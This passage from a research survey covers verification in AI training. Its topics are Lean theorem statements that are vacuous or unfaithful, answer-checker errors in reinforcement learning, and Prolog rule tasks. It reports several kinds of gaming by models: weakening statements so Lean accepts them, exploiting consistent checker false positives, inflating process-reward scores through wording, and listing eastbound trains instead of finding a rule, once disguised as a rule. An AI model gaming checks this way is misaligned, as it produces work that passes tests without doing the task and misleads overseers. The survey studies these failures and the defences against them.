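Fortnow had not checked the proof, but wrote two days after the announcement that it was safe to consider the hypothesis "toast". Lean was only one reason for confidence, because Anthropic had released its own refutation and two researchers had posted simpler proofs. Still, a Lean proof greatly reduces what a sceptic has to read. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, left aside the proof's correctness and checked whether the Lean statement was the right one. It was, although its bound on the number of steps is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper, but still enough to refute the hypothesis.

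Szeider also calculated that the algorithm with the paper's bound is no better than trying every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. This doesn't weaken the refutation, since the hypothesis is about what happens as *n* grows without limit. But the theorem doesn't imply faster software, and a reader couldn't learn this from the Lean proof.

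### True theorems with the wrong meaning

Lean's kernel checks a proof against a formal statement. It has no access to the informal theorem behind that statement, so it can't check whether the statement says what the mathematician intended. As *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) explains, a missing hypothesis or a weakened conclusion can leave a formal problem mechanically valid but misleading.

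Lean can verify a proof of the theorem "for every number *x*, if *x* is greater than 5 and less than 3, then *x* equals 100". The two conditions imply that 5 is less than 3, which is false, and anything follows from a falsehood. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but logicians call the theorem vacuous because no number satisfies its conditions.

Real contradictions are harder to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, in a theorem that was meant to be about the smallest period of a sequence. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period, but it defined "period" so loosely that this requirement could not be met. In a recent geometry project, *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the main theorems take published results as hypotheses, so they would be vacuous if any of those results were false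 as written in Lean. An AI agent found errors in two of these hypotheses. One was a mistake copied from the literature, and the other was a mismatch between the literature and the Lean version.

A program can catch some vacuous theorems. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary unknown statement and tests whether the proof still works. The proof about *x* still works because it never used the number 100, so its hypotheses are probably contradictory. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which uses Lean to verify claims about games, a separate audit flagged all six theorems that the experimenters had made vacuous. It missed theorems that referred to the wrong goal, because those were not vacuous.

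Subtraction causes a different problem. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and every Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type. Since −1 is not a natural number, Lean sets 0 − 1 to 0. The statement "for every natural number *n*, *n* − 1 is less than *n*" is therefore false, because at *n* = 0 it becomes 0 < 0. A prover that attempts it will fail every time, even though it looks obvious and is true of the integers.

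The same convention makes some false claims provable. "For every natural number *n*, *n* − 5 is at least 0" is false in ordinary arithmetic, where 2 − 5 is −3, but true in Lean, where 2 − 5 is 0. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers agrees with ordinary subtraction only when the answer isn't negative. Division by zero also gives 0 in Lean, and *ProofVMM* (2026) notes that the greatest lower bound of an empty set does too. Lean gives no error message in any of these cases.

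### How common the faults are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five widely used Lean benchmarks for such faults with programs that flag suspicious patterns, such as a division with no condition to rule out zero. The search produced 4,833 findings across 13 released versions of the benchmarks. Most are warnings, and some are false alarms because the missing condition appears elsewhere in the code. For 398 findings, there is a machine-checkable proof of the fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem.

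Neither number is an error rate, because the versions overlap and one theorem can trigger several warnings. More than half of the 398 proven faults come from one version of ProverBench, and nearly all of those arise because its files contain axioms or "sorry" placeholders that a prover could cite instead of finding a proof. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, has 141 proven faults in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. This probably underestimates its faulty statements, because the programs can't detect a missing condition. For example, an exercise in another benchmark, ProofNet, leaves out the textbook's requirement that a vector space be finite-dimensional, and nothing in the remaining code looks suspicious.

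The faults can make test scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible as written. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then solved three of them and another prover solved two, though neither had solved any before. Correcting ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores because the corrected theorems were harder.

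A badly stated theorem may do little damage in training. If it can't be proved, every attempt gets 0 and the theorem contributes nothing. If it is too easy, the model still has to write a valid proof and probably learns something. Vacuous theorems seem more harmful, because the model can earn reward by finding contradictions in the hypotheses instead of reasoning about the subject.

A bad statement matters more when someone reports the result. Aristotle, a prover made by Harmonic, solved a formal version of Problem 124 from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, this version was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The proof was valid, but it didn't settle the problem Erdős had in mind. Work on the same database exposed a missing hypothesis in Problem 56 and a condition attached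 to the wrong variable in Problem 480, so a prover can help detect bad statements if people are suspicious of easy successes.

### When the model writes the statement

In autoformalization, the model writes the theorem statement as well as the proof, and weakening the statement is often the simplest way to produce code that Lean accepts. A prover that receives a fixed statement can't do this. The M2F system, for instance, drafts its statements under a rule that counts only errors, so an edit that removes an error by dropping half of a theorem would count as progress.

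Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often Lean accepts a translation that has the wrong meaning. They had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search Lean's library and revise its work after reading Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% of all the translations also passed a check of their meaning by two model judges. Three human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had not. A majority agreed that 54 of these were wrong, which is 23.8% of all 227.

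Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with and without each of its tools. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the increase in well-formed translations, but nearly half of that increase consisted of translations the judges rejected. This is fairly direct evidence that optimising for the check can produce outputs that satisfy only the check, although the agent just used Lean's verdicts to revise its work and wasn't trained on them.

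A second audit gives examples of these errors. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had an agent translate a textbook on solving differential equations into Lean, whose main library barely covers the subject. One definition in the book introduces three quantities, but the agent defined only one. One theorem covers *n*-by-*n* matrices of any size, but the agent proved it separately for sizes 1 to 7. Other translations added hypotheses that the book doesn't require. Two of the researchers checked 20 of their model judge's verdicts by hand. They agreed with all 10 approvals and with 8 of the 10 verdicts that a translation diverged from the book.

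Newer models make far fewer of these errors on textbook material. GPT-5.2 accepted translations of 83% of Zhang and colleagues' statements from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each working with a single attempt and no tools, compared with 21% from GPT-5.2 itself. A closer review found real translation errors in only 4 of the 54 well-formed translations that GPT-5.2 rejected. The reviewers were models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which was therefore partly judging its own translations, but the reviewing procedure had matched human labels well on earlier cases.

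Translation errors also matter when Lean supplies a reward for answers written in ordinary language. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates an answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. Its precision is 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

### Ways to check the statement

If a trusted formal version of the theorem exists, a program can try to prove that the new statement and the trusted one imply each other. But any two proved theorems imply each other, because a proof of the second need not use the first. In this sense, "1 + 1 = 2" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. The equivalence test that Zhang and colleagues used therefore requires each proof to use the statement it starts from, and it limits how long the search can run, so it misses some genuine equivalences. Of 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted as faithful, it certified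 113 and left 70 undecided.

*ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single comparison with several smaller theorems, called shadows. If the intended theorem is that every multiple of 6 is a multiple of both 2 and 3, one shadow could state that every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 2, and another that it is a multiple of 3. A translation that leaves out the 3 doesn't yield the second shadow, so it fails. A check in the other direction requires the shadows together to imply the translation, which rules out extra claims. Han and colleagues write the checking proofs in advance, and most take a single step, so there is little room to prove a shadow without using the translation.

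Their verdicts agreed with those of experts 98.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for an equivalence test. The benchmark has 178 problems at postgraduate and research level, which are much harder to translate than textbook statements. The best system, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, produced Lean code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% passed the shadow test.

Both methods assume that the reference statement is correct. Han and colleagues withdrew one problem after finding an error in its reference. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, describe a ProofNet reference that covers only complex vector spaces, although the textbook statement also covers real ones. Experts had curated that benchmark, but other experts later judged the reference unfaithful. New theorems usually have no reference, so these methods are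 better suited to benchmarks and training data than to new results.

Back-translation checks a Lean statement without a formal reference. One model reads only the Lean statement and translates it into ordinary language, and another compares the translation with the original text. This can catch a missing condition, but the conventions that mislead people can also mislead the translating model. For example, it would naturally translate Lean's "*n* − 1" as "*n* minus 1", which omits that for natural numbers Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0. *Beyond LLM Judge* reports a case in which a judge approved the back-translation of a formula from a mathematical handbook, but a later review of the proof found that two of the theorem's hypotheses contradicted each other. This led the project to add its check for vacuous theorems.

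Developers can also ask a model to compare the Lean statement directly with the source. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrail, which does this for whole research papers and uses a separate program to trace any "sorry" on which a proof depends. The model never decides whether a proof is complete, so its mistakes can't cause LeanTrail to label an unproved theorem as proved. On 98 definitions and theorems, LeanTrail assigned the right status to 91.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol.

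When LeanTrail reported an item as fully formalized, it was wrong 17.9% of the time with Gemini and never with GPT-6 Sol. But with GPT-6 Sol it recognised only about half of the items that really were fully formalized. There were only seven such items, and 63 of the 98 had no Lean counterpart, so the overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well LeanTrail handles difficult comparisons. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm any item that LeanTrail reports as formalized.

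Harder comparisons give lower scores. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 197 statements from real Lean projects, and the best was right 82.7% of the time. That figure partly measures agreement between models, because GPT-6 Astra wrote the first version of the answer key and a person reviewed only the answers it was unsure about. Feng and colleagues asked models to locate every defect in a translation, and Astra found them all in only 34.3% of the faulty items. A model reviewer may therefore reject a bad statement for one defect and miss others, which is a problem if developers use its comments to guide repairs.

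That leaves human readers to check the statement, though they may not have to read all the code behind it. Qiu and colleagues mention a project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 pieces of Lean code, and a selection tool picked out 14 of them for a person to check. The reader still has to know Lean's conventions and notice what is missing. They also have to decide what counts as a faithful translation, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of cases. One disputed translation stated that a map never sends two different elements to the same place. The textbook also said that the map preserves multiplication. Two reviewers rejected the translation because it didn't state this property, and the third accepted it because the map's type in Lean already guaranteed it.

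## Answer checkers in mathematics and science

Many mathematics problems have a short answer, such as 7 or √2/2, and need neither a formal statement nor a proof. A program can compare the model's final answer with an answer key and ignore everything else the model wrote. Most open reasoning models learned partly from this kind of feedback. The program still has to decide whether two differently written answers are the same, even though this feedback seems to leave little room for open concepts.

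### From final answer to reward

The prompt usually tells the model to put its final answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, the notation in which mathematicians type formulas. The checker extracts the contents of the box and normalizes them into a standard form, for instance by deleting spaces. It then compares the result with the reference answer. The simplest checkers compare characters, so they reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. Others compare numbers, allowing for a small difference, so they accept 0.5. Still others use an algebra program such as SymPy to test whether two expressions are equal.

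Tülu 3 reports that changing only how answers were extracted from a model's output could shift scores on a set of competition problems by up to 10 points. DeepSeek-R1 then combined answer checking with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from an earlier DeepSeek paper. Gupta and Joshi report that DeepSeek's developers preferred rule-based rewards because they are hard for a model to exploit.

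GRPO dispenses with PPO's value model and compares several answers to the same question. The advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = ( *r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

where *r*ᵢ is its reward. Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer matches the key. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The first answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. Training makes the first answer more probable and the other three less probable.

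Now suppose the second answer was also right, but in a form the checker didn't recognise. With a correct verdict, both right answers would have had an advantage of 1. Instead, the second gets −0.58, so training makes this right answer less probable.

### Right answers in the wrong form

A checker's precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and its recall is the share of right answers that it accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both for three widely used rule-based checkers. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer matched the key, after finding that its judgements agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples. In mathematics, precision was at least 0.99, while average recall ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 depending on the checker. On a dataset of questions from physics, finance and other fields, precision stayed near 1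 but recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, so the checker with the lowest recall rejected about two of every three right answers.

Recall was also lower for stronger models. They solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be longer expressions with more equivalent forms, so a checker may work less well as models improve.

For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem in a large mathematics collection four times, and kept only the 226,000 answers that a common rule-based checker marked wrong. Two language models assessed each of these, and Xu and colleagues counted an answer as right only if both judged it right. By this test, 38.5% of the rejected answers were right. A manual review of 200 of them found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not of all right answers. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary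 language in the model's answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and differences of notation, such as writing an interval as a pair of inequalities.

Answer checkers can reject correct answers for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote about 5,000 reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four were the same software with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. Under one of those settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and the checker would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

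Another of Xin's checkers never rejected a rewrite, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of them. Those failures need a different fix from wrong verdicts, because the checker returned no verdict. It also accepted some wrong answers, such as 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative difference of 0.01%. That tolerance is reasonable for measured quantities. For smaller whole numbers, the checker rejected every answer that was off by one.

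Xin's rewrites used full stops and odd spacing more often than real models do, so these percentages don't measure error rates in training. But they show that a reported score depends partly on the checker's settings, which few papers describe.

### When two answers are the same

A programmer can quickly make a checker ignore full stops, but scientific answers are harder to compare because whether two answers are the same often depends on the question. Huang and colleagues give the example of a problem whose answer is an angle, where the key has π/4 and the model answers 45°. These are equal as angles, but a program that compares π/4 with 45 finds two different numbers. To accept "180 minutes" for "3 hours", a checker needs a table of units. Whether 9.8 is close enough to 9.81 depends on the precision the question requires, which the key doesn't record.

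Names are also hard to check. "Ethanol", "ethyl alcohol" and "CCO" all refer to the same substance, but a chemistry teacher who asks for the systematic name would accept only the first. Mathematics has a few similar cases (12/36 equals 1/3 but is a poor answer when the question says to simplify), though equality is usually well defined there. In science, "the same answer" is often an open concept, and a list of permitted forms is a proxy for it.

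False negatives of this kind reduce what a model learns. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule-based checker found no correct answer for about 50% of the problems, while the model judges found none for 35%. For the other problems in that gap, about 15% of the total, the model had answered correctly at least once, but GRPO provided no training signal because every reward in the group was 0.

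Huang and colleagues tried to recover these answers by passing the rule-based checker's rejections to a model judge. Training on the science data with rules alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 36.4% to 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. When a judge rechecked the rejections, the model reached 45.0%. A different judge accepted so many wrong answers that the trained model scored 35.9%, slightly below its starting score.

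### The signal factor J

False positives and false negatives both weaken the reward, and a short calculation gives the size of the combined effect. Let *a* be the false-positive rate, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and *b* the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a right one. A right answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong answer earns *a*. The difference is

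*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

If a share *s* of the model's answers is right, the average reward is *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves an average of (1 − *s*)*J* for a right answer and −*sJ* for a wrong one. With a perfect checker, *J* is 1 and these values are 1 − *s* and −*s*, so the checker's errors multiply both values by *J*.

In mathematics, a checker might plausibly accept 1% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones. Its *J* is then 1 − 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.89, so it preserves 89% of the signal. Some checkers in science reject 50% of right answers. If such a checker also accepts 1% of wrong ones, its *J* is 1 − 0.01 − 0.50 = 0.49, so it preserves about half of the signal.

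GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes these figures somewhat. If half of the answers are right, a perfect checker gives right answers an average advantage 2 higher than wrong answers. This gap is 1.79 with the first imperfect checker and 1.12 with the second.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random checker errors affect a whole training run. When *J* is positive, right answers become steadily more probable, and errors only slow this down. When *J* is 0, the checker is no better than chance and the model drifts. When *J* is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, and its accuracy began to fall where *J* crossed zero, as predicted.

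Models can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which trainers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate, where *J* is 0.4. The prediction that errors leave the final accuracy unchanged also assumes unlimited training. Rad and colleagues stopped training after a fixed amount, and with a *J* of 0.3 their model reached 15% or 16% instead of 21%.

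In one experiment, even random rewards, for which *J* is 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data, since it could complete more than half of them from the first 60% of their text. A higher score after training is therefore not enough to show that the model learned anything from the checker.

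### Errors that a model can learn to use

The formula for *J* treats the two error rates as constants, which is reasonable for random errors because the model can't make them more likely by what it writes. But most checkers are programs that make the same mistake whenever an output has a particular property. If the checker gives 0 to right answers with that property, the model can learn to write them differently, which lowers the false-negative rate. The model can also learn to produce more wrong answers with a property that the checker rewards with a 1, which raises the false-positive rate during training. When the false-positive rate reaches 100%, *J* is zero or negative, however accurate the checker was at the start.

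In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how checker errors affect training on decimal arithmetic, where a program can mark every answer correctly. They trained models with that perfect checker and with versions that made deliberate errors. Random errors and consistent false negatives mostly delayed learning. Consistent false positives did more damage when the model could learn to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepted. Accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect checker, stalled at 64.3% with one kind of false positive, and fell to 0.6% with another.

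Whether a model stalled or collapsed depended largely on whether outputs with the rewarded property also tended to be right. If they did, the model kept some of its skill after the reward reached its maximum, but if they tended to be wrong, training reinforced a bad way of doing arithmetic. The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the result, since one checker that accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than another still produced a worse model.

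When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on every tenth step, the stalling largely stopped, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse. This is discouraging for developers who hope to rely on a few careful audits, though the task was artificial and the errors were deliberate.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. Rule-based answer checkers do fairly well by this standard because their precision is high, so most of their mistakes are rejections of right answers, which slow learning. Loosening the rules to accept more right answers could make matters worse if it also lets in wrong answers that the model can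 learn to give.

Developers can't detect this from the reward alone, because it rises either way. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove more generally, in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, that the information available during training is usually not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing right answers. Their remedy adds separate audits of some outputs for correctness. In their experiments, it reduced the number of accepted errors and increased the share of right answers.

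### Wrong answers that many questions share

An error can also spread from one question to another. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. For each question, the checker rewarded the right product and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, which left the checker's false-positive rate unchanged. In one version each question had a different wrong answer, and in another all 64 had the same one.

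Li and colleagues measured what share of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. Under GRPO, this share fell by about 10 percentage points when the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each question, and rose by 66 points when it accepted the same one on every question. This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every question. If the checker accepts "99" on only one of the 64 questions, that question pushes the model towards "99" and the other 63 push it away. If the checker accepts "99" on all 64, they all push the model towards it. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model, so that nothing learned on one question could affect another.

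Li and colleagues compared two corrections to a checker that removed equally many errors. One dealt with a wrong answer common to all the questions, and the other dealt with scattered errors. The first led to accuracy 8 points higher than the second at one learning rate (the size of each training step) and 38 points higher at a larger one. Counting errors alone would not have shown this difference between the corrections.

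Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that this could explain why Chuyifei Zhang's leaky test suites did so little harm, since each exercise had its own gaps. Their model has about 100,000 parameters, they planted the wrong answers themselves, and the size of the effect varied a lot with the training settings, so it would be rash to expect a 38-point difference in a large language model.

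### Questions that have no answer

Even a checker that always correctly determined whether two answers are equal would leave some things unscored, including whether a question can be answered at all. An answer key contains only questions with answers. During training, "I don't know" always earns 0 and a guess occasionally earns 1, so the reward favors guessing even when the model can't solve the problem.

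Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the consequences. They started with about 40,000 competition problems and used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite some of them so that they had no definite answer, for instance by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The task is to find the missing number, which is 7. Without the words "starting from 1", the numbers could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 missing, or from 18 to 52 with 21 missing. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

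Shi and colleagues trained four models with reinforcement learning and tested them on a set of unanswerable word problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave this reply to 30% of the problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also refused less often after training.

Their remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table gives the results for two of the models as percentages, with ordinary training first in each cell and training with the unanswerable problems second.

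| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| *Refusals on unanswerable questions* | | |
| Word problems written by people | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 |
| Problems altered by o3-mini | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 |
| Factual questions | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 |
| *Right answers on answerable questions* | | |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 |
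| AMC 2023 (competition problems) | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 |

All of the unanswerable training problems were mathematical, so the improvement on factual questions suggests that the models learned something more general than how to spot a missing number. The loss of accuracy was small on most tests but not all, and it grew with the share of unanswerable problems. A Llama model's average accuracy fell from 36% to 25% when these problems made up half of the training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed when the share was 10% and refused reliably only when it reached 30%.

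The label "unanswerable" is sometimes wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations by hand and judged about 87% to be sound. Some of the remaining problems still had answers, so the training must sometimes have rewarded a model for giving up on a problem it could have solved. The reward also depends on one exact phrase, so a model that explained which condition was missing but didn't write "I don't know" in the box would have received no reward.

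### Confidence

A refusal can't express partial confidence, and often the most useful reply is an answer with a statement of how likely it is to be right. Plain answer matching ignores such statements, so an answer gets the same reward whether it is marked as 99% certain or as a guess.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and changed the reward to

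*c* − ( *q* − *c* )²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade predictions. Suppose that an answer has a 10% chance of being right. A model that states 0.1 earns 0.01 on average, and a model that states 0.9 earns −0.63. In general, if the chance of being right is *p*, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the average reward is then *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and saying so.

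A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and similarly for other levels. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the new reward. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% with ordinary training to 62.1% with the new reward. In mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

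The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six tests unlike the training questions, the model's calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training, and 0.21 after training with the new reward. An error of 0.21 is still large for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

The answer checker's errors also affect the new reward, because *c* is the checker's verdict. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, a model that is certain to be right gets the highest expected reward by stating 90% confidence. If a science checker rejects half of them, the best statement is 50%. The model would learn to predict the checker's verdict, so its calibration would look excellent if developers measured it with the same checker.

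### Valid steps

A language model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. An answer checker gives this solution the same reward as a valid one, and GRPO makes the whole solution more probable, including the crossing out. The method fails on most other fractions, so training on many problems should discourage it to some extent, but a flawed step that usually leads to the right answer can survive.

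*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies a setting where a program could check both each decision and the reasons for it. The paper reports that checking the decision alone was no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. This is expected because both explanations come with the same decision.

The steps of a solution are hard to check when they are written in ordinary language, and translating them into Lean brings back the problem of faithful translation. The usual alternative is a process reward model, a language model trained to score each step, but this gives up the exact rules that made answer checking attractive. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 43% of the reward that a model had gained from such a scorer vanished when the experimenters rephrased its solutions. Much of the gain had come from wording that raised the score. In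 another experiment, the trainers used the process reward model only when every answer in a group was wrong, which avoided the reward hacking that had occurred when its scores were the whole reward.

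## Logic programs: correct outputs without the intended rule

A model can also write its reasoning as a logic program, a list of facts and rules from which software derives conclusions. Prolog is the best-known language for this. The Prolog line

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. Prolog applies such rules mechanically, so anyone can trace a conclusion back to the facts and rules behind it. But a checker that looks only at the conclusions can't tell whether the program contains the intended rule or reaches the same results in another way.

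### Listing trains instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains. They asked for a minimal rule that picks out the eastbound trains and captures the pattern in their attributes. The toy task below is of this kind and includes a column of new names used later.

| Train | Its car | Direction | New name |
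|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | red, short | east | t3 |
| train1 | red, long | east | t1 |
| train2 | blue, long | west | t4 |
| train3 | green, short | west | t2 |

The rule "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" gives the right direction for all four trains. So does a program with just two facts, "train0 is eastbound" and "train1 is eastbound". The program can leave out the other two trains because Prolog treats whatever it can't derive as false. Only the rule is useful for predicting the direction of a fifth train.

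An extensional check runs the program on the given trains and accepts it if every label is correct. Developers use it because people can write the same rule in many ways, and comparing the text with a reference answer would reject good rules. The check accepts both the rule and the list.

Helff and colleagues' isomorphic check gives every train and car a new name, keeps attributes such as colour unchanged, and runs the same program again. With the new names in the table, the rule correctly picks out t3 and t1. The list fails because train0 and train1 no longer exist. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the extensional check but fails the isomorphic one.

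They tested models on 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The table shows every model that took shortcuts and, for comparison, two that didn't.

| Model | Genuine rules, hardest tier | Shortcuts, hardest tier | Shortcuts, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
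| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule for only 3% of the tasks in the hardest tier. With only an extensional check, it would have scored about 77% on that tier, compared with about 50% for GPT-5.

Most shortcuts were plain lists of eastbound trains, or close to it. GPT-5 once wrote a list in the form of a rule, which said that a train is eastbound if it has one of several individually named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may create pressure to conceal shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule, so GPT-5 wrote its list as one.

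Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR, because the models they classed as trained without it, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, took none. This comparison is suggestive, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and some models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either. A closer comparison is between Olmo-3, which took no shortcuts, and Olmo-3.1, which had more of the same kind of training and took 13. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer, but it also found many more genuine rules, so the extra reasoning didn't only produce shortcuts.

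### Training under each check

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps each, one with the extensional check as its reward and the other with the isomorphic check. Throughout training, they scored both models with both checks, with a maximum score of 10.

With the extensional reward, the model's extensional and isomorphic scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. With the isomorphic reward, the gap stayed near zero. The extensional reward was therefore enough to teach the model to take shortcuts, and the stricter isomorphic reward removed the incentive. These results come from one run per check, with a fairly small model and one kind of puzzle, but the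 difference is large.

The repair was possible because the designers could specify exactly which details shouldn't matter, the names of the trains and cars. It also took little work, since a program can do the renaming. According to the project's demonstration page, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the task collection includes both checks.

Renaming doesn't rule out every kind of list. In the toy task, "a train is eastbound if it has a short red car or a long red car" describes the two eastbound trains one by one. This rule passes both checks because the attributes keep their names. On a larger task, a model could write a similar description of each eastbound train. Comparing the two scores can't detect these answers, but testing the program on new trains or limiting its length would catch many of them.

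A model that doesn't have to write down a rule can also perform well without having learned it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested whether models could work out the hidden rules of text games. Models that stated the rules better tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was only 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some models may have succeeded by looking up similar examples they had already seen.

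### Prolog programs with little to audit

In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) wanted programs that a person could audit. A Prolog program's output follows from its code, whereas a model's prose may not reflect how it reached its answer. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,750 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The model reasoned in prose and then wrote a Prolog program, which a Prolog system ran.

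The study compared three rewards. The basic reward gave 2 points if the program produced the right number, 1 point for a wrong number and half a point for other attempts, plus smaller amounts for Prolog syntax and the required layout. The second also rewarded similarity to a reference program. The third added points for structure, meaning helper facts or rules and arithmetic constraints, but cut those points to a fifth of their value if the program just stated its final answer. It also shifted weight from similarity and layout to correctness and structure as training went on.

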